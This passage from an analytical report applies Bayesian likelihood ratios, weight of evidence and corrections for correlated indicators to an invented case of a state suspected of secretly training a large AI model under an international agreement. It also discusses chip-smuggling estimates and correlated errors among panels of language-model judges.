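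Kelly and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which analysts rated the accuracy of the same graded information twice. Their ratings were less stable when the two grades pointed in opposite directions, as in A5 or E1, which is when having two grades should help most. Insufficient training may be part of the problem. Only 62 per cent of the 74 Canadian and British analysts recruited for Kelly and colleagues' own study said they were familiar with the scales.

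The top content grade can also lead to double counting. If an analyst upgrades the hypothetical insider's story because satellite images show cooling equipment where the insider said it would be, then listing the images as separate evidence counts them twice.

### Why the invented case uses 5

No table converts B2 into a likelihood ratio, so analysts have to estimate the rates for violating and compliant states themselves.

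In the invented case, the analysts assume that about 240 people would know of an undeclared run, slightly fewer than the 287 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, by Baker and colleagues' count. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the inspectorate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or 21 per cent. The analysts also assume that 5 per cent of states attract a similar but false report, whether or not they are cheating. Of every five false reports, they attribute two to honest misunderstandings, two to people who invent a story out of malice or for money, and one to a rival government planting it.

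Among 100 violating states, 21 therefore produce a true report. About 4 of the other 79 produce a false one that happens to point the right way, for a total of 25. Among 100 compliant states, 5 produce a report, all of them false. The ratio is 25 to 5, or 5. If *g* is the chance of a genuine report from a violating state and *f* the chance of a false one from any state, the general formula is:

Likelihood ratio = (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*) ÷ *f*

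The ratio depends heavily on *f*, the share of states that attract a false report. It would be about 22 if *f* were 1 per cent, and 2.9 if *f* were 10 per cent. Fabrication with AI tools will tend to raise *f*, as will rivals who want to embarrass an innocent state.

A report can be more likely false than true and still be good evidence. If one state in ten were violating, about 70 per cent of these reports would be false, but one such report would still raise the probability of a violation from 10 to 36 per cent. Mulligan writes that most people who walk in and offer their services to an intelligence station are likewise unhelpful in one way or another.

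Checking an unpublished detail could change the ratio a lot. Suppose genuine insiders get such a detail right 80 per cent of the time, and false reporters 20 per cent. A confirmed detail would then raise the ratio from 5 to about 18, while a wrong one would lower it to 1.8. The figure of 18 is probably too high, because a rival intelligence service that planted the story might well get the detail right. The hypothetical insider has described a large unreported project but given analysts nothing new to check, so the ratio stays at 5.

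### When nobody speaks

On the same figures, 75 per cent of violating states and 95 per cent of compliant ones would produce no insider report, a ratio of 0.79. Silence would lower a 10 per cent probability of a violation only to about 8 per cent. If false reports are equally common in both groups, the ratio for silence is the chance that nobody who knows about a run speaks, or 1 − *g*, which depends on how many people know and how safe they feel speaking.

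| People who know of the run | Ratio for silence if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of speaking | Ratio if each has a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 240 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 1,254 (contributors listed for Google's Gemini) | 0.29 | Below 0.001 |

The figures in the right-hand column are too optimistic for a police state. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but surveillance that frightens one engineer will frighten the others too. A government can also choose a small, loyal team and not tell most workers what they are building it for. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would place future projects in higher rows of the table.

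A good whistleblower programme may increase the evidential value of silence more than that of a report. If rewards and safe channels made each of the 240 people ten times as likely to speak, but also quadrupled the rate of false reports to 20 per cent, the likelihood ratio for a report would fall slightly, from 5 to 4.6, while the ratio for silence would fall from 0.79 to 0.09. Silence would then be strong evidence of compliance, provided that the state really let its engineers talk to inspectors alone.

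## Combining the indicators into one probability

The released model, the power load, the cooling equipment, the surplus chips and the insider report now each have a likelihood ratio. Analysts combine these ratios using the odds form of Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by each ratio in turn, as in the earlier example of 100 states.

The usual version of Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation given the evidence, E, as P(E if violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(E). The probability of compliance given E has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(E), which would be hard to estimate, and leaves the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

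### The invented case as if the indicators were independent

Before considering the five indicators, the analysts in the invented case put the probability of an undeclared run at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The table adds the indicators one at a time. For the released model it uses the first ratio, 6, which does not account for large-scale distillation.

| Evidence added | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
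|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Released model | 6 | 6 to 49 | 11% |
| Electricity use | 3 | 18 to 49 | 27% |
| Cooling equipment | 4 | 72 to 49 | 60% |
| More chips than declared | 3 | 216 to 49 | 82% |
| Insider report | 5 | 1,080 to 49 | 96% |

The five ratios multiply to 1,080 in any order. If the analysts had started from a prior of 0.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 199, the same evidence would have given odds of 1,080 to 199, or a probability of 84 per cent.

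Both results assume that the indicators are independent, which nobody has tested yet. The statistician I. J. Good points out in *Weight of Evidence* that this must be true among violating states and also among compliant ones. In each group, states with an unexplained power load must be no more likely than the rest to have suspicious cooling equipment. The ordinary data centre that could explain both signs would make them dependent among compliant states. Until the analysts have accounted for that, they shouldn't quote 96 per cent to any government.

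The ratio for the model is also generous. Using the later figure of 2 lowers the product to 360 and the two probabilities to 88 and 64 per cent.

### Weight of evidence

The last column of the table is a poor guide to how much each indicator matters. The cooling equipment seems to add 33 percentage points and the insider's report only 14, yet the insider's report has the higher ratio. It added less because it came last, when the probability had little room left to rise.

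Logarithms remove this distortion. Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so weights add where ratios multiply. Alan Turing used the idea in wartime codebreaking, with Good as his main statistical assistant (Good, 1979, *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*). Turing named the unit the ban because clerks entered the weights on sheets printed in Banbury. A ban is a factor of ten in the likelihood ratio. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, is a factor of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive.

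In decibans, the model contributes 7.8, the insider 7.0, the cooling equipment 6.0, and the electricity and the chips 4.8 each, for a total of 30.3. A prior of 2 per cent is −16.9 decibans, which brings the total to 13.4, or odds of 22 to 1. A prior of 0.5 per cent is −23.0 decibans. That lowers the result by 6.1, about as much as the satellite images of the cooling equipment add.

Turing also calculated in advance how much evidence a codebreaking procedure would yield on average. The same calculation here shows that all five indicators together would yield an average of only 4.8 decibans from a violating state. That is a factor of about 3, which would raise a 2 per cent prior to about 6 per cent. The average is low because violating states often fail to show an indicator, and its absence then counts against a violation. If the indicators were independent, only about 1 violating state in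 500 would show all five, so the invented case is unusually lucky for the analysts.

The averages also suggest which indicators to spend money on. The cooling equipment has a higher likelihood ratio than the chip surplus, but it yields 0.6 decibans on average, compared with 1.1 for the chip surplus, because so few violators show it.

### Where a prior could come from

One source for the starting probability that a state is cheating is the record of older treaties, though the same record can support quite different numbers. If three of a treaty's 150 parties are known to have run secret programmes at some point in 40 years, the rate is 2 per cent. But if each programme lasted ten years, only 0.5 per cent of parties were cheating in an average year, which is the more relevant figure for whether a state is cheating now. If inspectors caught only one programme in four, that figure rises to 2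 per cent.

Good describes the same difficulty in criminal trials. The initial probability of guilt is tiny if the accused is treated as a random inhabitant of the world, and much larger if they are treated as a resident of the village where the crime took place. An AI inspectorate would have to decide whether to start from every member of the agreement, or only those with enough chips and engineers to attempt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The second group is more sensible, since a state without the means can't be a violator.

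The state's incentives and capacity can refine the figure. *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions* uses an organisation's motivations and key resources to set prior probabilities for different routes to a nuclear weapon. *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement* recommends drawing on experts as well as history, because the reasons why states seek nuclear weapons change over time. The case for consulting experts is stronger for AI, because there is no history to draw on.

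Whatever its source, the prior must exclude the evidence that will be used to update it. If an expert raises the prior because the state has imported a lot of chips, and the analysts then multiply the odds by 3 for the chip surplus, they have counted some of the same imports twice. An expert who first heard of the state because of its surprising new model has the same problem, and may be unable to estimate what the odds were before the model appeared.

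Governments will dispute the prior more than anything else in the calculation, because it is in effect a judgment of a state's honesty made before seeing the evidence. A suspected state will call a high prior discriminatory, and its rivals will call a low one naive. Listner and colleagues considered giving every state the same prior, which would answer the charge of discrimination but not of naivety.

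The technical body doesn't have to win this argument. It can report the combined likelihood ratio by itself and show where it leads from several starting points:

| Prior | Result if the model's ratio is 6 | Result if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 64% |
| 2% | 96% | 88% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% |

A government that thinks the suspected state almost certainly honest can then find its own row. If all the rows pointed the same way, the quarrel over the prior would hardly matter. Here they don't, and the governments would need to argue about whether 0.1 per cent is a reasonable place to start. (All the results still assume independence.)

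### Searching many sites

Analysts who search widely enough will find something suspicious even in an honest state. Suppose a state has 1,000 industrial sites where a developer could hide a data centre, and a satellite test flags 80 per cent of hidden data centres and 1 per cent of innocent sites. If the state has no hidden data centres, the test will still flag about ten sites.

The state's prior probability of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, is for a hidden data centre somewhere in the country. If there is at most one, and it is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 sites, each site starts at 0.002 per cent. The test has a likelihood ratio of 80, so a flag raises the probability for any one of those ten sites to only 0.16 per cent. Multiplying the state's prior odds by 80 would wrongly give that site a probability of 62 per cent.

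Ten flags leave the probability for the state as a whole at 2 per cent, because an honest state would average ten and a state with one hidden data centre only about 0.8 more. About 1.6 percentage points of that probability now fall on the ten flagged sites, and the remaining 0.4 on the 990 others. The search is still useful because it gives the analysts ten places to study closely. If a second test had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, a site flagged by both would have a probability of about 11 per cent.

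*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A system watches 1,000 attributes of every person in a city, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. The chance of matching *any* 15 or more is about 1 in 4,400, so in a city of a million innocent people the system flags about 226. An analyst who collects oddities about a country and decides afterwards which of them count is quoting the first probability when the second kind applies.

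Forensic statisticians have argued for over two decades about a related case, where police find a suspect by searching a large DNA database. As Pollanen recounts, one side holds that the search makes a coincidental match more likely, and the other that the likelihood ratio for the match is unchanged. The arithmetic for the flagged sites is consistent with both points, since the ratio was still 80 but each site's prior was a thousandth of the state's.

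The problem gets worse as secret sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would therefore produce 100 to 300 false alarms instead of 3 to 13. Smaller sites are also harder to detect. An automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

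A large search can work well if its users treat the results as leads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project in which machine learning picked 50 new leads for human review out of more than four million records. The researchers' methods identified at least ten entities that the US government then added to an export control list during the project. That is good evidence that such searches find real targets, though a listing is a government's judgement and the summary gives no count of false leads.

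The ratios in the invented case already allow for some searching, because they compare states that show a sign anywhere with states that don't, but they hold only for an equally thorough search. If analysts checked 100 sites in each country and wrongly found an unexplained load at 1 per cent of them, 63 per cent of honest states would show at least one. Even if every violator showed one too, the ratio could not exceed 1.6.

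### Evidence about a state and evidence about a site

Of the five indicators, only the power load and the cooling equipment relate to the industrial site. So 96 per cent, even if it were right, would be the probability that the state has an undeclared run somewhere. The probability of finding that run at the industrial site must be lower.

The figures behind the electricity ratio show roughly how much lower the probability is for a particular site. Of 100 violating states, 30 showed an unexplained load. But a violating state can also have a smelter or an ordinary data centre, and if innocent loads are as common there as elsewhere, about 22 of the 30 would come from the secret site. Even if inspectors were certain of the violation, they would go to the wrong place about one time in four if they relied on power readings alone.

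The opposite mistake is to treat national evidence as evidence against one site in particular. The surprising model raises the odds for every possible hidden site in the country by about the same factor, so it doesn't help an analyst choose between them.

Keeping separate accounts prevents both mistakes. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, did something similar in their nuclear work. *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information* (White, Whitney and Gastelum, 2013) describes replacing a single comprehensive model with a set of linked ones, each for a sub-problem that suits a different kind of expert. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* reports that the laboratory's models cover state-level indicators, engineering topics and the characteristics of particular facilities.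 An AI inspectorate could likewise first assess whether the state has an undeclared run, then use the answer to set the prior for whether the run is at this site.

### When expected evidence is missing

When analysts look for an indicator and don't find it, its absence has its own ratio, which is 0.65 for the chip surplus. If the chip accounts in the invented case had balanced, the result would have been 83 per cent instead of 96. Leaving the chips out would have given 88 per cent, which is too high because it ignores the balanced accounts. If analysts looked for all five indicators and found none, the probability would fall from the 2 per cent prior to about 0.5 per cent.

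Good reports a theorem of Turing's that can be used to check whether analysts are counting absent indicators properly. It says that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. For an honest state, the false hypothesis is that it cheated. One honest state in ten shows an unexplained load and gets a ratio of 3, and the other nine get 0.78, so the average is 1. An analyst who ignores absences gives those nine a ratio of 1 instead, which raises the average to 1.2. If the analyst does this for all five indicators, the average product for an honest state is 2.7, so the method is biased against honest states before any evidence is collected.

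Analysts must also distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "we did not look". If clouds covered the site all month, the cooling equipment indicator gets a likelihood ratio of 1.

Nuclear test-ban monitors have tried combining weak indicators on a large scale. They use a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect underground explosions, and software groups the stations' detections into possible events. The software ignores stations that detected nothing, even if a real event of that size should have registered there. Human experts later rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events in a ten-year dataset. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to build the experts' reasoning into the software.

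Each of 45 stations has an estimated probability *p* of detecting an event of a given size, depth and location. A station that detected the event adds log *p* to the event's score, and one that was working but detected nothing adds log (1 − *p*). The score therefore falls sharply when a working station misses an event it was almost certain to detect. Stations that were out of service add nothing.

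They tested the method on 61,658 events from a year of data not used to build it, and set each version to keep 95 per cent of the real events. A simple version, which used the event's size and depth and some station counts, rejected 30 per cent of the false events. Adding how well the recorded signals fitted the supposed event raised that to 35 per cent. Also scoring which stations had and had not detected the event raised it to 59 per cent. A more opaque machine-learning method that used the same scores and the raw detection patterns rejected 72 per cent.

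These figures measure agreement with experts, whose decisions were treated as the right answers. The task was also to tell real events from false ones, which is easier than telling explosions from earthquakes. The improvement is still large, and most of it came from information that the software had been discarding. An AI inspectorate could copy the structure but not the training, because Cohen and colleagues had 587,407 events with known labels, while the rates for undeclared AI training would all be expert guesses.

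They also left location out of the final decision rule. Including it might have helped, but a state could exploit a rule that tended to dismiss events in certain places. Similarly, if an AI inspectorate routinely dismissed power loads at smelters, a state could hide undeclared training by building a data center at one.

### Other ways to combine the evidence

A scoring matrix is good enough for deciding which of 50 states to study first, but it is a bad way to estimate how likely it is that one of them has cheated. Analysts grade each indicator, say from 0 to 3, and add or average the grades. Many organisations would start with this method. It needs no probabilities and little training, and anyone can see that each state got the same treatment. But the total can only rank states, unless the points are proportional to weights of evidence, in which case adding them amounts to applying Bayes'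 rule. Averaging is worse than adding, because a weak new indicator can lower the score while strengthening the case against the state. Two indicators graded 3 average 3, for example, but adding a third graded 1 lowers the average to 2.3.

A team of experts can instead read the whole file and agree on a judgement. This takes time and a wide mix of knowledge, but experts can notice things that no formula includes, such as a delivery date that makes the insider's story impossible. The number of automatic events that the seismic experts rejected shows how useful this can be. However, nobody outside the team can check how it got from the evidence to the answer, and another team might reach a different one. As a partial remedy, Good suggests judging the odds on all the evidence directly, then judging them again piece by piece, and checking whether the two results agree. If a team says "probably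 innocent" about a file whose ratios multiply to 1,080, it should find out whether it has spotted a flaw in the ratios or failed to believe its own estimates.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst combine evidence without choosing a prior. For each source, the analyst divides a total of 1 among the possible conclusions and can leave some of it uncommitted. For an insider report, the analyst might assign 0.5 to "violation" and leave 0.5 uncommitted between "violation" and "no violation". If the analyst then assigns 0.4 to "violation" for satellite images and leaves 0.6 uncommitted, the combination rule leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 uncommitted and gives a "belief" of 0.7 in a violation. Unlike a single probability, the theory distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Safeguards researchers have built an evaluation method on it.

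Shafer's theory can give badly misleading results, though. Five sources that each assign 0.4 to "violation" and leave the rest uncommitted produce a combined belief of 0.92, without anyone having to estimate how often honest states show the same five signs. The standard rule for combining sources also assumes that they are independent, so the result has the same problem as the 96 per cent figure. I. J. Good, who spent his career on weighing evidence, admitted that he had not yet understood the theory, and a suspected government might reasonably object that it doesn't understand it either.

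Bayesian networks come closest to what the invented case needs. A network is a diagram in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probability of another. An analyst could draw a point for "ordinary data centre at the site" with arrows to both the power load and the cooling equipment, and the software would then stop counting them as two independent pieces of evidence. It can also update every probability when a new fact arrives. The drawback is that the analyst has to estimate so many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32, one for every combination, and nobody has ever seen most of those combinations.

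Coles, Dalton and colleagues built such a network at the Pacific Northwest laboratory to estimate how inclined a state is to develop nuclear weapons (*Utility of Social Modeling*, 2011). It combined technical capability with motives, such as rivalries and diplomatic isolation, and with the barriers that treaties create. They had data on more than 150 countries from 1939 to 2000, but most variables showed little correlation when all the countries were analyzed together. They therefore relied on published theory and experts to draw the arrows and set the probabilities.

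They tested the network by comparing its estimates for past years with two political scientists' classification of each country as not interested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them. The full network was closer to that classification than a purely technical version 59 per cent of the time. Its average distance from the classification, where zero is perfect agreement, was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the technical version and 0.86 for one that used only social factors.

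This supports combining different kinds of evidence, but the network was not accurate in absolute terms. Nearly all the countries were classified as not interested. For each of these, a forecaster who gave equal probability to all five of the network's levels, from "very low" to "very high", would be 0.88 away from the classification on the same scale. A forecaster who always answered "very low" would have beaten the network easily but missed every nuclear programme. Coles and colleagues warn that the political scientists' classification may be wrong, and that the results depend on how they converted its categories into probabilities.

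*Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* proposes feeding safeguards information into a network of this kind alongside the political factors. An AI inspectorate would do better to start with a much smaller network containing the five indicators, the listed explanations and the few causes that could produce more than one indicator. The inspectorate's analysts could explain every number to the government under suspicion. They could also change doubtful estimates one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

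## Correcting for indicators that share the same errors

The 96 per cent result in the invented case comes from multiplying five likelihood ratios as if the indicators were independent. But an ordinary data centre at the industrial site would produce both the power load and the cooling equipment, and a newspaper story about the site could prompt someone to make up an insider report. Once the analysts allow for such links, and for distillation, the probability falls below 50 per cent.

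### The ratio for a second indicator

The correct rule is hardly more complicated than the wrong one. Analysts multiply the prior odds by the ratio for the first indicator, as before. They then multiply by the ratio for the second indicator *given the first*, as Good does. With V for a violation and C for compliance, the combined ratio for indicators A and B is:

P(A if V) ÷ P(A if C) × P(B if A and V) ÷ P(B if A and C)

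The analysts should therefore assess the cooling equipment by comparing only states that already have an unexplained power load. The next table divides 100 violating and 100 compliant states by which of the two signs they show. The split is invented, but it keeps the earlier rates for each sign (30 and 10 per cent for the load, 20 and 5 per cent for the cooling).

| What the state shows | Violating states | Compliant states | Ratio |
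|---|---|---|---|
| Power load and cooling equipment | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Power load only | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cooling equipment only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 68 | 89 | 0.76 |

Of the 30 violating states with a load, 18 (60 per cent) also have the cooling equipment. Of the 10 compliant states with a load, 4 (40 per cent) do. The second ratio is therefore 1.5, and the two signs together have a ratio of 4.5 instead of 12. Analysts who start with the cooling equipment get the same combined ratio, because the load then has a ratio of only about 1.1.

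The absences of different signs are also correlated. Multiplying the separate ratios for "no load" and "no cooling equipment" gives 0.65, but the last row of the table gives 0.76 for the two together. Finding neither sign is weaker evidence of innocence than multiplying the ratios suggests, because a state that hides one of them well has probably hidden the other.

Dependence can also make a case stronger. An unexplained load makes it more likely that a violating state is one of the 60 in 100 with a hidden site, and those states usually have surplus chips. About 58 per cent of violating states with a load would have a surplus, compared with 45 per cent of all violating states. If surpluses in compliant states were unrelated to power loads, the ratio for the chips would rise from 3 to 3.9. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, proved that when some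 reports are missing or contradict one another, linked reports can similarly support a hypothesis more than independent ones would. Analysts therefore have to estimate how often the signs occur together in each group of states, rather than discount every related indicator by a fixed percentage.

### Where the links come from

The power load and the cooling equipment are linked partly because both indicate how much power the site uses. An image of large chillers therefore mostly confirms the meter readings. It helps rule out a smelter or a faulty meter, but adds little evidence about what the computers are doing. If the site is an ordinary undeclared data centre, its chips also link both signs to the surplus.

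An insider report can depend on public information. The ratio of 5 rests on the assumption that 5 per cent of all states attract a false report. But people talk about a state with a surprising new model and an unexplained power load, which gives fabricators something to copy and makes honest employees suspicious of harmless projects. Suppose that 30 per cent of states that already show the other four signs attract a false report. Among 100 violating states that show those signs, 21 would produce a genuine report and about 24 of the other 79 would produce a false one, for a total of 45. Among 100 compliant states that show them, 30 would produce a false report. The ratio is then 45 to 30, or 1.5. If the report included an unpublished detail that proved correct, it would regain much of its lost value as evidence.

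Several agencies may also pass on a single story. If three governments each tell the inspectorate about the secret project, an analyst might multiply the odds by 5 three times, which would raise a 2 per cent prior to 72 per cent. But if all three heard it from the same insider, the second and third reports have likelihood ratios of 1, and the probability should rise only to 9 per cent. This may have happened over Natanz, if the American briefing and the exiles' press conference came from the same source. Intelligence agencies rarely identify their sources, but the inspectorate can at least ask each agency whether it has its own source.

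Finally, someone may plant several signs at once. In the earlier figures, a rival government was behind one in five false insider reports, so a rival would plant a false report about 1 per cent of compliant states. That rival might also forge customs papers to create an apparent surplus of chips. If it always did both, the combined ratio for the insider report and the surplus would be about 7 instead of 15. If 1 in 100 compliant states is the victim of a complete set of planted signs, the ratio for that set can't exceed 100, however many signs it contains.

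### The invented case again

The next table applies the two corrected ratios, then lowers the released model's ratio from 6 to 2 to allow for distillation. The distillation adjustment is unrelated to links between the indicators.

| Indicator | As if independent | Corrected for links | Also allowing for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Electricity use | 3 | 3 | 3 |
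| Cooling equipment | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| More chips than declared | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Insider report | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Product** | **1,080** | **121.5** | **40.5** |
| Probability from a 2% prior | 96% | 71% | 45% |
| Probability from a 0.5% prior | 84% | 38% | 17% |

Correcting for shared errors lowers the probability of undeclared training from near certainty to slightly below 50 per cent, even though there are no new facts. With the lower prior, the state is probably innocent. The five indicators together are still evidence, because they raise a 2 per cent probability more than twentyfold.

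The ratio of 3 for the chips is the most questionable number left. Among violating states with both a load and cooling equipment, about 60 per cent would have surplus chips, because most of them have hidden sites. The ratio stays at 3 only if about 20 per cent of compliant states with both signs have surplus chips. Many of those states have an ordinary data centre that nobody declared, so 40 per cent is quite possible, which would lower the ratio to 1.5 and the final probability to 29 per cent. The invented case keeps 3, but anyone presenting the 45 per cent to a government should mention this uncertainty.

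### How many sources an estimate really has

Some evidence is numerical, such as an estimate of the computation used to train a model or the number of chips smuggled into a country. If several teams estimate the same number, averaging their estimates cancels some of the errors, but it cancels less when the teams make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* estimates each have an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always match). The variance of the average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides by *n*²:

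Variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as good:

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

This effective number comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As *n* grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.

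| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If five teams each estimated the invented model's training computation to within a factor of three, and their errors were independent, the average would be accurate to within a factor of 1.6. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because every team relied on the same guess about the amount of training text, the factor would be 2.3. If all five teams assumed ordinary training when the developer had distilled the model, averaging their estimates would not reveal the mistake.

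Experts tend to agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an experiment in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors and 0.82 to 0.96 among economic modellers. These figures can't go straight into the formula, which uses correlations between *errors*, because they also reflect agreement when experts are right.

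In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, two experts agree more closely when the clues they use are correlated and when they weight those clues similarly, and less closely when their judgements contain more random error. Two careful analysts with the same file and the same training should therefore reach nearly the same answer, whether or not the file is misleading. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explain why an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. An inspectorate would gain more from one analyst with different data than from several with the same file.

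The formula applies to numerical estimates of equal quality, so analysts shouldn't use it to discount the five ratios in the invented case. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) extends the idea to experts who each state a probability. Its results match the formula's at both extremes. Experts who all make the same errors are no more accurate together than one of them alone, while the information from independent experts adds up in full.

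### Two estimates of the same smuggling

Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling shows how hard it is to tell whether two estimates are independent. One estimate, based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The other, based on resale inside China, has a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined them into the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million given earlier, which is narrower than either.

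Five cases are on both of Epoch AI's lists of evidence, but they cover only about 9,200 H100e, roughly 3 per cent of the diversion list. The overlap may be larger. A Financial Times investigation of resale found sales of about 44,000 H100e, and some of those may be the same servers that American prosecutors described in the largest diversion case. Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them, so no chip is counted twice in the total. But if a broker exaggerated his sales to a journalist, both estimates would be too high.

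The range narrows because each run of the simulation picks one plausible figure for diversion and one for resale, then averages them, giving more weight to diversion. If the picks are independent, both figures are rarely very high at once, so extreme averages are rare. The published range is about as wide as independent errors would make it.

That narrowing is justified if both methods measure the same total and their errors have different causes. This is largely true, because the resale estimate doesn't use the detection rate, the biggest unknown in the diversion estimate. But both methods rely on some of the same press reports, and Epoch AI used the known diversion cases to help estimate the share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers, which is an input to the resale estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives a range of about 250,000 to 1.8 million.

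The narrowing would not be justified if one of the methods might simply be wrong. The average of a good estimate and a bad one can miss the truth while looking more precise than either. An analyst who suspects this should pick one method at random in each run and use its figure alone, which here would give a range of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million. The choice makes a modest difference in this example, but it would matter more to an argument that depended on smugglers having brought in at least 250,000 H100e.

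Epoch AI did correct for the same problem inside the resale estimate. The range would have been unrealistically narrow if the model had treated every dealer's sales as independent, because high sales by some would cancel out low sales by others, and too wide if it had treated all dealers as identical. The model therefore lets each dealer vary but adds a shock that affects the whole market. It also applies a shared shock to the three parts of 2025, because adding three independent periods would have made that year's estimate look more certain than 2024's.

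When two estimates share some of their data, analysts do better to combine the underlying data than to average the results. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) covers experts whose opinions are linked because they share information. Suppose two teams each estimate the size of a typical shipment from 10 cases, and 4 of the cases are the same. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and the average of their answers is about as accurate as an estimate from 14 cases, whereas an analyst who got both lists and removed the duplicates would have 16 cases.

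### Analysts who use the same AI models

Five analysts who each read a different indicator and never discuss the case may still share errors if they all use the same language model to summarise documents or judge how suspicious something looks. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using models from different companies helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

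In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of models). The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore overstate the odds that a unanimous answer was right by a factor of about a thousand.

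Larger panels have the same problem. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions were worth about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing the family helped somewhat, and the panel beat every individual judge. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about two effective votes from 32 models on the same kind of task as Kohli's. On other measures, such as how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people. An inspectorate that quotes an effective number should therefore state which measure it is based on.

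Forecasting is closer to what the analysts do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 real-world questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since forecasters who all sensibly say 50 per cent are all wrong by the same amount. More worryingly, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If newer models share that tendency, asking several of them whether a state is cheating would produce a false consensus that it is.

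Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to experienced human forecasters after ChatGPT's release, and found none. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models look too similar depends on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions they pick. If some questions are harder, even unrelated models will fail on them together. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The objection matters less for an inspectorate, because models that fail together on a hard case will mislead it whatever the reason.

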